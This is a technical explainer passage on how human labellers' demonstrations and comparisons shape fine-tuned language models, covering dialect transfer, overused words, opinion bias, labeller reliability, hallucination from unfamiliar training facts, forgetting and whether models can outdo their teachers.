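| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, assistant | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
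| Llama 3.1, assistant | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models are almost identical on this measure. Assistant training raised the difference by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Chooi describes this as Llama 2 moving towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moving away from it.

Llama 2's assistant is further from both Nigerian and American English than its base model is, but the shift away from American English is twice as large. Both changes are tiny compared with the distances themselves, and Chooi gives no margin of error for them. Even the base models are closer to the Nigerian texts than to the American ones, which is hard to explain by dialect and suggests that the two collections differ in other ways.

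Contractions provide more concrete evidence. Chooi ranked bigrams by how well their frequencies fitted the proposed transfer. The ten that best linked Llama 2's assistant with the Nigerian texts included "it is" and "is not", while the ten that best linked Llama 3.1's assistant with the American texts included "it's a" and "it's not". Nigerian writers tend to write formally, partly because many Nigerians learn English at school and treat formality as a sign of education.

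Chooi considers two objections. Younger Nigerians may write less formally, and in one survey 87% of students at a Nigerian university said they used contractions. Assistant training might also make any model more formal, although Llama 3.1 became less formal.

Genre seems a more serious problem. The American list also includes "i was", "and then" and "trying to", which would suit a story or a blog, while the Nigerian list includes "such as", "should be" and "by the", which would suit a report. Chooi acknowledges that differences in subject matter between the collections could explain more of the result than dialect does. He found no Nigerian and American collections that matched in subject.

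Chooi chose Nigeria because of the word "delve". In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that chatbots overused it because Nigerian labellers did. The word was about four times as common in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones. Its frequency rose eightfold between Llama 2's base and assistant versions, and sixfold in Llama 3.1. But the counts were small. The number of bigrams containing "delve" rose from one to seven in Llama 2 and from two to 12 in Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 assistant, supposedly free of Nigerian influence, also used the word more often than the Llama 2 assistant, and Chooi draws no firm conclusion.

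Chooi also presumes that Meta used Nigerian labellers. He considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, and notes that Meta later bought 49% of the company, but neither point shows who worked on Llama 2. Meta could also have trained Llama 3.1 partly on data it had collected before the platform closed, and the two assistants differ in size and in how Meta chose their SFT data. The study offers a plausible mechanism and a suggestive result on contractions, but it is weak evidence that a dialect passed from labellers to a model. Even if one did, the comparison could not show whether it came from the labellers' own writing or from their choices between model answers.

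### Overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to trace the words that chatbots overuse to labellers' comparisons. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers published in 2020, before chatbots were common, and had the base and assistant versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue each one from its midpoint. The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors had in the second halves of their abstracts.

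This shows that the habits arose after pretraining, but not at which stage, because Meta's assistant had been through SFT and safety training as well as training on comparisons. Juzek and Ward favour the comparisons as the explanation because they know of no evidence that SFT causes overuse.

They tested that explanation by asking 400 people, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of similar abstracts. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words that the assistant uses especially often. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and the remaining participants chose that abstract 52.4% of the time. The effect was statistically significant but very small, and it was reversed for pairs in which one abstract contained "nuanced".

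A preference this slight could still matter, because training on comparisons can amplify it. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength `β` for drifting from the SFT model leads to

```
π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )
```

where `r` is the reward. The reward-model formula turns a 52.4% preference into a difference in reward of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. If `β` is 0.05, the favoured abstract becomes e^(0.096/0.05), or nearly seven times, as likely relative to the other as it was before. Meta trained Llama 3 with direct preference optimisation, which does without a separate reward model but has the same theoretical target.

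Imitation has no such multiplier, so a model that matches its demonstrations uses "delve" as often as the people who wrote them. An extreme rate therefore suggests that training on comparisons caused it, unless the demonstrations contain the word at that rate. Real training never reaches the theoretical target exactly, so the calculation shows only that Juzek and Ward's explanation is possible. Their experiment did not involve demonstrations, so it can't rule them out as a cause.

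Some evidence suggests that SFT contributes too. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected short answers to 96 prompts from 105 models, then tested models whose developers had published a version after each training stage. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the share of answers matching the most popular one rose from 23% to 54% with SFT, the largest increase of any stage. Part of this rise reflects the model learning to answer at all.

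The base model never chose "serendipity" when asked 200 times to pick a word, but after SFT it became one of the model's answers. In the SFT data, an artificial tool for producing random words returned "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. A model can therefore acquire an odd preference from demonstrations even if no human writer had it.

Other accounts name a cause without enough evidence. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines emphatic self-correction, as in "not a tool but a partner", and says RLHF is probably the decisive source. It acknowledges that it inferred this from research on single words, since it did not compare base models with assistants.

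Some of these habits also appear outside English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news text written by people with news text written by a model. In its English samples, "emphasize" appears 16 times in the human text and 5,180 times in the model's. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the model overuses a verb with that meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. The Korean study suggests that a model tuned mostly on English data might overuse translations of the same words when it writes in other languages. If so, a small group of English-speaking labellers could influence text in languages they don't know, though it is unclear whether this would come from the demonstrations they write or the responses they choose.

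### Opinions

Demonstrations alone can change the positions a model takes. Solaiman and Dennison used 80 answers and no comparisons to move GPT-3 towards the views they had written down. InstructGPT's labellers answered far more prompts asking for opinionated content, about 1,100 if the published share of such prompts holds for the whole set.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave finished models questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from public opinion about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected some groups poorly, including people over 65. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

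These polls measured finished models, so they don't show whether a lean came from what labellers wrote, what they preferred or how the developer instructed them. But when labellers disagree, training on demonstrations should have a different effect from training on comparisons. Suppose 75% of labellers support compulsory voting and 25% oppose it, and each writes and chooses accordingly. A model that imitated their demonstrations perfectly would argue for compulsory voting three times out of four. Training on their comparisons could almost eliminate the minority view, because a 75% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. With `β` at 0.05, that difference multiplies the odds in favour of the majority answer by more than a billion.

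Demonstrations can pass on a group's disagreements along with its opinions, while training on comparisons tends to make the model present the majority's opinion as if everyone shared it. In practice the contrast is less sharp, because developers often instruct labellers to write balanced answers to political questions, and the model then learns the developer's idea of balance.

### How well preferences carry over to other labellers

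A separate group of labellers, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the 40 labellers whose work was used to train it. This suggests that InstructGPT did not mainly learn the quirks of those 40 people.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of people whose judgements it had not seen. They divided the labellers into five groups, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices made by labellers in the group left out. Random guessing would predict 50%, so 19.6 of the 22.4 points above chance carried over to new people. This is good evidence that the reward models had learned mostly shared preferences.

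However, the labellers may also have had similar circumstances. The unscreened group came from the same vendors as the original team, and the five groups in the reward-model test were all part of that team. Neither test included, say, retired farmers or people who distrust chatbots. GPT-3 was also easy to outperform, since people who disagree about politics can still agree that an answer is better than a list of further questions.

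An overall average can hide disagreement on sensitive subjects too. About 7.7% of the prompts in the reward-model data asked for opinionated content. If the whole 2.8-point drop came from those prompts, accuracy on them would have fallen by about 36 points. Nothing suggests this happened, but it could not be detected from the average. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

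Both tests concern labellers' comparisons of answers, so they don't show how much of one team's phrasing the model learned from the demonstrations. A labeller can prefer the better of two answers without caring whose style it resembles.

Even one person's preferences are less stable than assumed in these tests. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of model answers. The students chose between the answers in one session and scored each answer separately in another. Two students choosing between the same answers made the same choice, including "no preference", 59% of the time. A student's direct choice matched the one implied by the same student's scores only 60% of the time.

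So changing the form of the question altered the students' judgements about as much as changing the student did. Most of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Some of what a model learns from its labellers therefore comes from how the developer asked them, as with the sample questions in instructions.

### Giving careless labellers less weight

Since ordinary SFT takes every answer at face value, a developer might want to estimate each labeller's reliability during training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for tasks in which labellers choose from a fixed list of `K` answers. Their method treats a label from person `i` as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

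```
P(label = y | x, i) = β_i · π(y | x) + (1 − β_i) / K
```

Here `β_i` is the labeller's expertise, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for complete reliability (it is unrelated to the `β` in reinforcement learning). Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. This requires a record of who supplied each label, but not the correct labels.

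The formula makes the model less responsive to people it has come to distrust. Compared with ordinary SFT, the push from each label shrinks by the factor

```
β_i · π(y | x) / [ β_i · π(y | x) + (1 − β_i) / K ]
```

Suppose there are four options and the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.05. If the labeller's expertise is 0.9, the factor is 0.64, so the surprising label still has a substantial effect. If the expertise is 0.1, the factor is 0.02, and the label has almost no effect.

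Ghiasvand and colleagues tried this on Flan-T5 models of up to 780 million parameters. One test used crowd workers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With a single label for each comment, the middle-sized model reached 84.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 92.4% with REALM. REALM beat every alternative on three such datasets with workers of very uneven quality, but made no difference on a fourth, whose trained raters were all about equally good. The researchers had deliberately built the labelling pools from the most and least accurate people, so REALM would probably help less with a normally screened team.

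They also ran tests with simulated labellers. One used PIQA, a test of practical knowledge in which each question has two possible answers. One labeller was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%, so about 37% of the labels were correct. The largest model, trained in the ordinary way, scored 26%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned the majority's wrong answers and, because it always picked the likelier option, gave them even more often than the labellers did. With REALM, the score was 76%.

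PIQA also accounts for most of a trend that Ghiasvand and colleagues emphasise. In this three-labeller set-up, REALM's average advantage grows from 6.7 points in the smallest model to 17.3 in the largest. Without PIQA, it grows only from 8.0 to 9.0, so there is little reason yet to expect much larger benefits in bigger models.

Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test REALM on free-form answers, and it cannot handle them in its present form. With four options, a careless labeller picks each one a quarter of the time. A paragraph has no equivalent figure, because careless writers don't choose words at random, and their prose may be fluent and on topic but wrong. A version for demonstrations would need some model of careless writing.

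Like the agreement scores used to screen labellers, it could also make a writer look careless simply because their politics or dialect differed from the rest of the team's. The model would then learn less from someone whose demonstrations could have broadened its range.

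## Answers that do not fit what the model knows

A contractor's answer can do harm even when it is correct. The same sentence can train one model to recall a fact and another to make one up, depending on what each learned in pretraining. Gao (2021) pointed out in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a human demonstrator may know more than the model that imitates them. The best-known version of the argument is in OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

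### What the writer knows and what the model knows

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman pictures a pretrained model as holding a network of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars as science fiction, the model almost certainly has that fact already and only learns to state it. But if a demonstration gives "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that title never appeared in the pretraining text, the model learns to answer confidently with a title when it has none to recall.

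The table shows what a demonstration teaches in each case, assuming that writers answer when they know a fact and admit when they don't.

| | The model knows the fact | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer knows it** | The model learns to state what it knows | The model learns to assert what it does not know |
| **The writer does not know it** | The model learns to withhold what it knows | The model learns to admit ignorance |

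An invented example shows how the training loss produces harmful results. A labeller looks up the birthdays of 1,000 obscure people, none of which the model knows. Until it has memorised some of them, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. If each date is one token, the loss is ln 365, or 5.90. If the model instead keeps half its probability for "I don't know", the loss rises to 6.59. Training therefore drives the probability of "I don't know" towards zero, even though that would be the right answer to give a user.

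In the second case, a labeller is asked to name the capital of Toledo District in Belize, doesn't know it, and writes "I'm not sure". The model gives the correct answer, Punta Gorda, a probability of 0.70 and "I'm not sure" a probability of 0.05. If we treat each answer as one token, the loss is 3.00. The gradient on the logit for "Punta Gorda" is 0.70, so training pushes that logit down more than any other.

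Labellers can't avoid these cases by being careful, because they usually don't know what the model knows. Having another model write the answers doesn't solve the problem either. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT knows things that the small model does not.

He also suggested a remedy. Models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question, so developers could include demonstrations that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error. Reinforcement learning would then teach the model when to do each.

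### Training on facts the model lacks

Researchers can estimate what a model knows by questioning it repeatedly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's PaLM 2-S and a large set of short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They put each question to the base model with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true for 36% of the questions, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right every time.

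They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions. Its accuracy, in per cent, roughly followed

```
accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U
```

where `K` is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and `U` is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy on such a set fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

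The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples barely reduced accuracy, but after 50 epochs they reduced it a lot. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly at its best point and 55.8% at the end of training.

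This raises doubts about InstructGPT's 16 epochs of training, which Ouyang and colleagues chose because human ratings kept improving. A rater can prefer an answer without noticing a factual error in it. But training on varied prompts differs from training on trivia, and they did not run this test.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". With half the training set relabelled this way, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the original answers. A developer would have to decide whether avoiding so many errors is worth losing some correct answers.

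Training on facts that the base model got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, while training only on highly known facts gave 40.5%. The less familiar examples seem to have taught the model to retrieve facts it could not reliably recall.

The study used one model and answers of a few words. Its main test also does not quite measure the problem Schulman described, in which a model becomes more likely to answer when it does not know the answer. The model in the study answered every question, so its falling accuracy shows that it was getting known facts wrong.

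### How a model guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the bluffing directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer those questions usually have. They expected the model to then give that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

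Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four options. In another, they were spread evenly for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. Both resulting models favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread across the four options, and the second's approached half B and half C.

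The researchers compared three sets of training labels for open trivia questions. When every training question was labelled with its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labelled "I don't know" instead, the model gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. The third set had just as many "I don't know" labels but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions, and the behaviour of the model trained on it did not vary with familiarity.

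The first of these results supports Schulman's claim about assertion, and the third supports his claim about withholding. The third is also the most relevant to human writers, because their gaps in knowledge only loosely match the model's. If a developer simply asks labellers to be honest about what they don't know, the model may learn to express doubt about the wrong questions.

Reinforcement learning can set the boundary more precisely, as Schulman hoped. In another experiment, the model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess scores −1.75 points on average. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for declining to answer, but declined them when doing so scored 0. If declining scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 60% sure, since at 60% its expected score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

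### Human answers and the model's own

The experiments so far used short answers, chosen because they are easy to mark. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the longer answers that people write for assistants. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 prompts with the best human answers from OpenAssistant, the volunteer-written dataset. They also had the base model answer the same prompts, giving it five similar prompts with their human answers as examples each time.

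The researchers tested the models by asking for biographies of 183 people and scoring the biographies with FActScore, which breaks a text into individual facts and measures the share that are correct. The last column shows how often, on general requests, an AI judge preferred the model's answers over those of the model trained on human answers.

| Source of the training answers | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Preferred |
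|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| People | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0% |
| The base model | 48.5% | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1% |
| The base model for factual prompts, people for the rest | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |

Replacing the human answers with the model's own removed about six wrong facts and 1.5 correct ones from each biography. This fits the knowledge argument. But even the model trained on its own answers scored 4.6 points below the base model, so more than half of the 8.4-point drop with human answers remained. Some of the remaining drop probably comes from length, since all the fine-tuned models included more facts and so had to include less familiar ones. On FAVA, another set of factual prompts, the model trained on human answers scored slightly higher, at 54.4% against 53.3%.

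A smaller experiment in the same paper compares only text written by a model. Lin and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with a search tool. On the test biographies, the tool raised the base model's FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%. Yet the model trained on the biographies written with search scored 35.7%, while the one trained on those written from memory scored 37.9%. The gap is small, but it is the reverse of what one would expect if accurate training data simply made a model more accurate.

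The paper also shows that training on preferences helps only if the preferences reward accuracy. Training the model further, after it had learned from human answers, to favour more helpful responses raised the number of wrong facts per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. Training it to favour more accurate responses instead lowered the number from 26.8 to 23.9.

### Interference between similar facts

Schulman treats hallucination as a habit of answering. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose that much of the damage is forgetting, because learning a new fact disturbs similar ones already stored in the model. They first repeated the earlier result with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. When they trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. There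 was no such fall when they left out the unknown facts.

They then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two further groups, random characters replaced one or two pieces of the assembled name. If fine-tuning on unknown facts only teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, training on any of these groups should do equal harm. The table gives the results for 10,000 invented facts. It also shows how similar each group is to real cities in the base model's internal representations, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction.

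| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented facts, the fall reached 39 points for realistic names but never exceeded four for random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in every case. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory in which similar subjects share storage. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, and this effect grows with the similarity between the two names' representations.

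This is good evidence that forgetting depends on similarity, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. A random identifier looks nothing like a city, so the model could learn to guess about identifiers without also guessing about real places. Kaplan and colleagues also count only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, and Kang and colleagues' results still support him on those.

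Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that training on unknown facts of one kind, such as locations, also reduced accuracy on other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. They took this as a sign of a general habit. The effect was weaker on these other questions, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3 on questions of the same kind, so a combination of habit and interference seems more likely than either alone.

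### Hallucinations that start before fine-tuning

Demonstrations can't be the only cause of hallucination, since Lin and colleagues' base model got nearly half its biographical facts wrong before it was fine-tuned on any demonstrations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some errors follow from pretraining even if the training text contains no mistakes. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

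This limit applies to models that keep reproducing the statistics of their training text. A model could avoid it by replying "I don't know", and fine-tuning could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues think developers have little incentive to teach this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds some threshold `t`, and deducting `t/(1 − t)` points for a mistake, which is nine points at a threshold of 90%.

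If they are right, rewriting demonstrations to match what the model knows will have a limited effect as long as developers choose between finished models by their test scores. A model that guesses will usually score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that expresses uncertainty.

### Correct answers in improbable words

A human answer can also fit the model badly when both know the fact. Labellers have their own turns of phrase, and training on an unusual phrase changes the model more than training on one it would have used anyway. The standard measure of this mismatch is perplexity,

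```
perplexity = exp( L / T )
```

where `L` is the loss on the answer and `T` is its number of tokens. A perplexity of 15 means that, on average, the answer was as unpredictable as one drawn evenly from 15 options at every token. The lowest possible value is 1.

For the earlier question about the capital of France, one labeller writes "It is Paris", and the model assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.50. Another writes "Paris, naturally", and the model assigns 0.60 to "Paris", 0.05 to the comma and 0.01 to "naturally".

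| Answer | Loss | Perplexity | Upward push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Paris | 2.41 | 2.2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.50 |
| Paris, naturally | 8.11 | 14.9 | 0.40, 0.95, 0.99 |

Both answers are correct, and the model gave the second labeller's opening word a higher probability than the first's. Nearly all the extra training pressure comes from a comma and an adverb. If many demonstrations contain stylistic choices like these, much of the training teaches the model to imitate a labeller's style, and the resulting changes can disrupt unrelated abilities.

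Perplexity depends on both wording and knowledge, and in a long answer wording usually has the larger effect. Suppose a model gives 99 tokens of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.90 each, and gives the remaining token, an unfamiliar date, a probability of 0.001. The answer's perplexity is 1.19, compared with 1.11 if the date had been as familiar as the rest. A correct but chatty answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.50 would have a perplexity of 2.0. A developer who kept only low-perplexity answers would therefore discard the harmless chatty answer and keep the one more likely to teach the model to invent dates.

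A developer also cannot solve the problem by training the model on a random sample of its own answers. In the example, the model opens with "Paris" 60% of the time. Each of those samples pushes the score of "Paris" up with a force of 0.40, and each of the other 40% pushes it down with a force of 0.60, so on average the pushes cancel out and the model learns nothing.

Training a model on its own answers is useful only if something makes them better than its usual output. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, five human demonstrations in the prompt improved the answers, and fine-tuning taught the model to answer in the same way without them. A developer could also have the model rephrase a labeller's answer, or collect several good answers to a prompt and keep the one with the lowest perplexity. Human judgement would still determine the content, and the model would have less unfamiliar wording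 to learn.

### Keeping the model close to its own answers

Another approach leaves the demonstrations alone and changes the loss. In the version of self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used, the developer saves a copy of the model early in fine-tuning. From then on, the model minimises

```
loss on the demonstrations + λ · KL(saved copy ‖ model)
```

where `KL` is the divergence introduced earlier, here averaged over the tokens of the training answers, and `λ` sets how strongly the model is held to the copy's probabilities. (Kaplan and colleagues also rescale the probabilities before comparing them.) They trained the copy for one epoch on known facts, so that it had learned the format of the task but no new information.

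With this extra term, accuracy on other known facts fell by about two points from its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary SFT, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Methods that instead restrict changes to the model's parameters left accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. So how far training moves the parameters is a poor guide to how much a model will forget, and changes in its answers matter more.

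A developer who only wants to teach a way of answering can also keep the model from learning new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it still correctly answered 93% of the questions about other facts it already knew.

They tested both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers come from a model. An AI judge preferred the base model's responses 38.8% of the time. That rate rose to 50.5% after ordinary SFT, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% after ordinary SFT, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The net loss under ordinary SFT is much smaller than in the trivia experiments, which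 suggests that those experiments exaggerate what happens with ordinary assistant data. The loss also shows that training on model-written answers can cause forgetting.

These results help explain why reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting than SFT. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just produced, so none can be very improbable under the model, and developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Kaplan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shenfeld and colleagues as evidence that limiting this drift reduces forgetting. They also describe a 2026 method from Shenfeld and colleagues in which the model trains on its own answers, guided by a copy that has an expert's demonstration in its prompt. The model can then learn a new behaviour from the expert without copying the expert's sentences.

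However, the advantage seems to depend on where the answers come from, not on using preferences. Lin and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to their smaller Llama 2. When both the preferred and rejected biographies came from the model's own memory, with the more accurate ones preferred, it scored 41.6%. When the preferred biographies came from the version with a search tool, it scored 23.5%, far below either model trained by SFT.

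### Familiar wording or a better teacher

Model-written answers have often produced better assistants than human-written ones, but familiar wording may not be the reason, because a developer who replaces contractors' answers with a stronger model's also changes their length, layout and quality. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by having the base model write its own answers, without a stronger teacher. The model's biographies became more accurate, but its responses to general requests were, if anything, slightly less popular.

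Ichinose and colleagues provide another way to separate the two explanations. Before trying their altered answers, they trained three base models on ordinary answers from three finished assistants. If familiarity matters most, each base model should do best when trained on answers from an assistant in its own family. The table gives scores on WildBench and AlpacaEval, with the AlpacaEval scores adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage. Higher is better on both.

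| Model trained | Test | Answers from Qwen3 8B | Answers from Qwen3 30B | Answers from Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildBench | 44.0 | 42.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | WildBench | 60.2 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | WildBench | 30.4 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval, adjusted | 47.9 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | AlpacaEval, adjusted | 53.5 | 53.1 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | AlpacaEval, adjusted | 29.3 | 32.5 | 33.0 |

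On WildBench, all three models did best with Gemma's answers, though Qwen only barely, which suggests that Gemma was the better teacher. On the adjusted test, Qwen did best with Qwen's answers and Gemma with Gemma's, as familiarity would predict. But Llama, which belongs to neither family, also did best with answers from the smaller Qwen assistant. It scored 6.5 points higher with them than with Gemma's answers, and Qwen's lead was only slightly larger, at 7.2 points. Familiarity is therefore not needed to explain most of Qwen's apparent preference for its own family. Gemma's preference is more suggestive of a familiarity effect, but Gemma was also the smallest of the three models, and it scored only half a point higher with its own family's answers than with the larger Qwen assistant's.

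Whether a teacher belongs to the same family as the model is also only a rough proxy for low perplexity. Neither test mainly measures factual accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues note that WildBench's grading may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A teacher that looks better on WildBench could therefore still be training the model to assert things it doesn't know.

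## Whether a model can surpass the people who wrote its examples

A better writer gives a model better answers to copy, whether that writer is a person or another model. It is less clear whether the model can outdo the writer.

The argument that it can't starts from the mixture of writers that a perfect imitator reproduces. If writer `i` supplied a share `w_i` of the answers, with average quality `R_i`, and all the writers answered the same mix of prompts, the imitator's average quality is

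```
R_model = Σ w_i · R_i ≤ max R_i
```

A model that only imitates its writers performs at the weighted average of their levels, so it can be at most as good as the best writer, and it is worse if any of the others are less able. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for writers who contribute equal shares of the examples.

The loss also does not favor answers better than those in the demonstrations. If every labeller proves a theorem in 20 lines, training makes the model less likely to produce a four-line proof it learned in pretraining.

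However, writers do not always answer the same mix of prompts. Suppose a lawyer's answers score 6 out of 7 on law and 3 on medicine, while a doctor's score 3 on law and 6 on medicine. Each averages 4.5 over an even mix of questions. If the developer sends legal prompts to the lawyer and medical prompts to the doctor, a model that imitates both will average 6. It outperforms each of them overall, although it is no better than the lawyer at law. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and lists it as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources. The other two are skill denoising, which removes errors, and skill generalisation, which takes a model beyond what any one source could do.

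### Why Meta stopped buying demonstrations

Meta's developers thought they had reached such a limit while building Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that the team began SFT with public instruction datasets but found many of them too uniform and poor in quality, especially for dialogue. The team set aside millions of these examples and had vendors' annotators write several thousand better ones, which notably improved the results. It stopped collecting annotators' examples when it had 27,540.

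The researchers examined 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with the model's. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the annotators', so they decided to put more of their annotation effort into comparisons. They eventually collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for every demonstration.

This was a small, informal check, and Touvron and colleagues give no win rate for it. The finding also fits the ceiling argument, since a perfect imitator's answers should beat randomly chosen human answers about half the time. A model at that point has learned most of what it can from imitation but hasn't surpassed the people who wrote its examples.

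Touvron and colleagues go further and say that the model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". Strictly, the formula implies that a perfect imitator would perform at the annotators' average, which is lower than that cap. They make the same point when they say that the model also learns from the annotators' worst writing. They found that the reward model quickly learned to give poorly written answers low scores, and RLHF then made such answers progressively rarer.

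Touvron and colleagues argue that people can judge writing that is better than their own, much as someone who can't paint can still criticise a painting. If so, annotators' comparisons can guide a model to write better responses than any annotator could have demonstrated. They credit RLHF with the ability of language models to outperform human annotators on some tasks, but they cite two other studies for this and don't test it themselves.

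RLHF sometimes used the same loss as training on demonstrations. For the first four versions of the chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling. The model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest, much as it would on a demonstration. Suppose the model writes an excellent answer 5% of the time. The chance of at least one excellent answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the reward model scores excellent answers above the others, the training set will contain a far higher proportion of them than the model normally produces.

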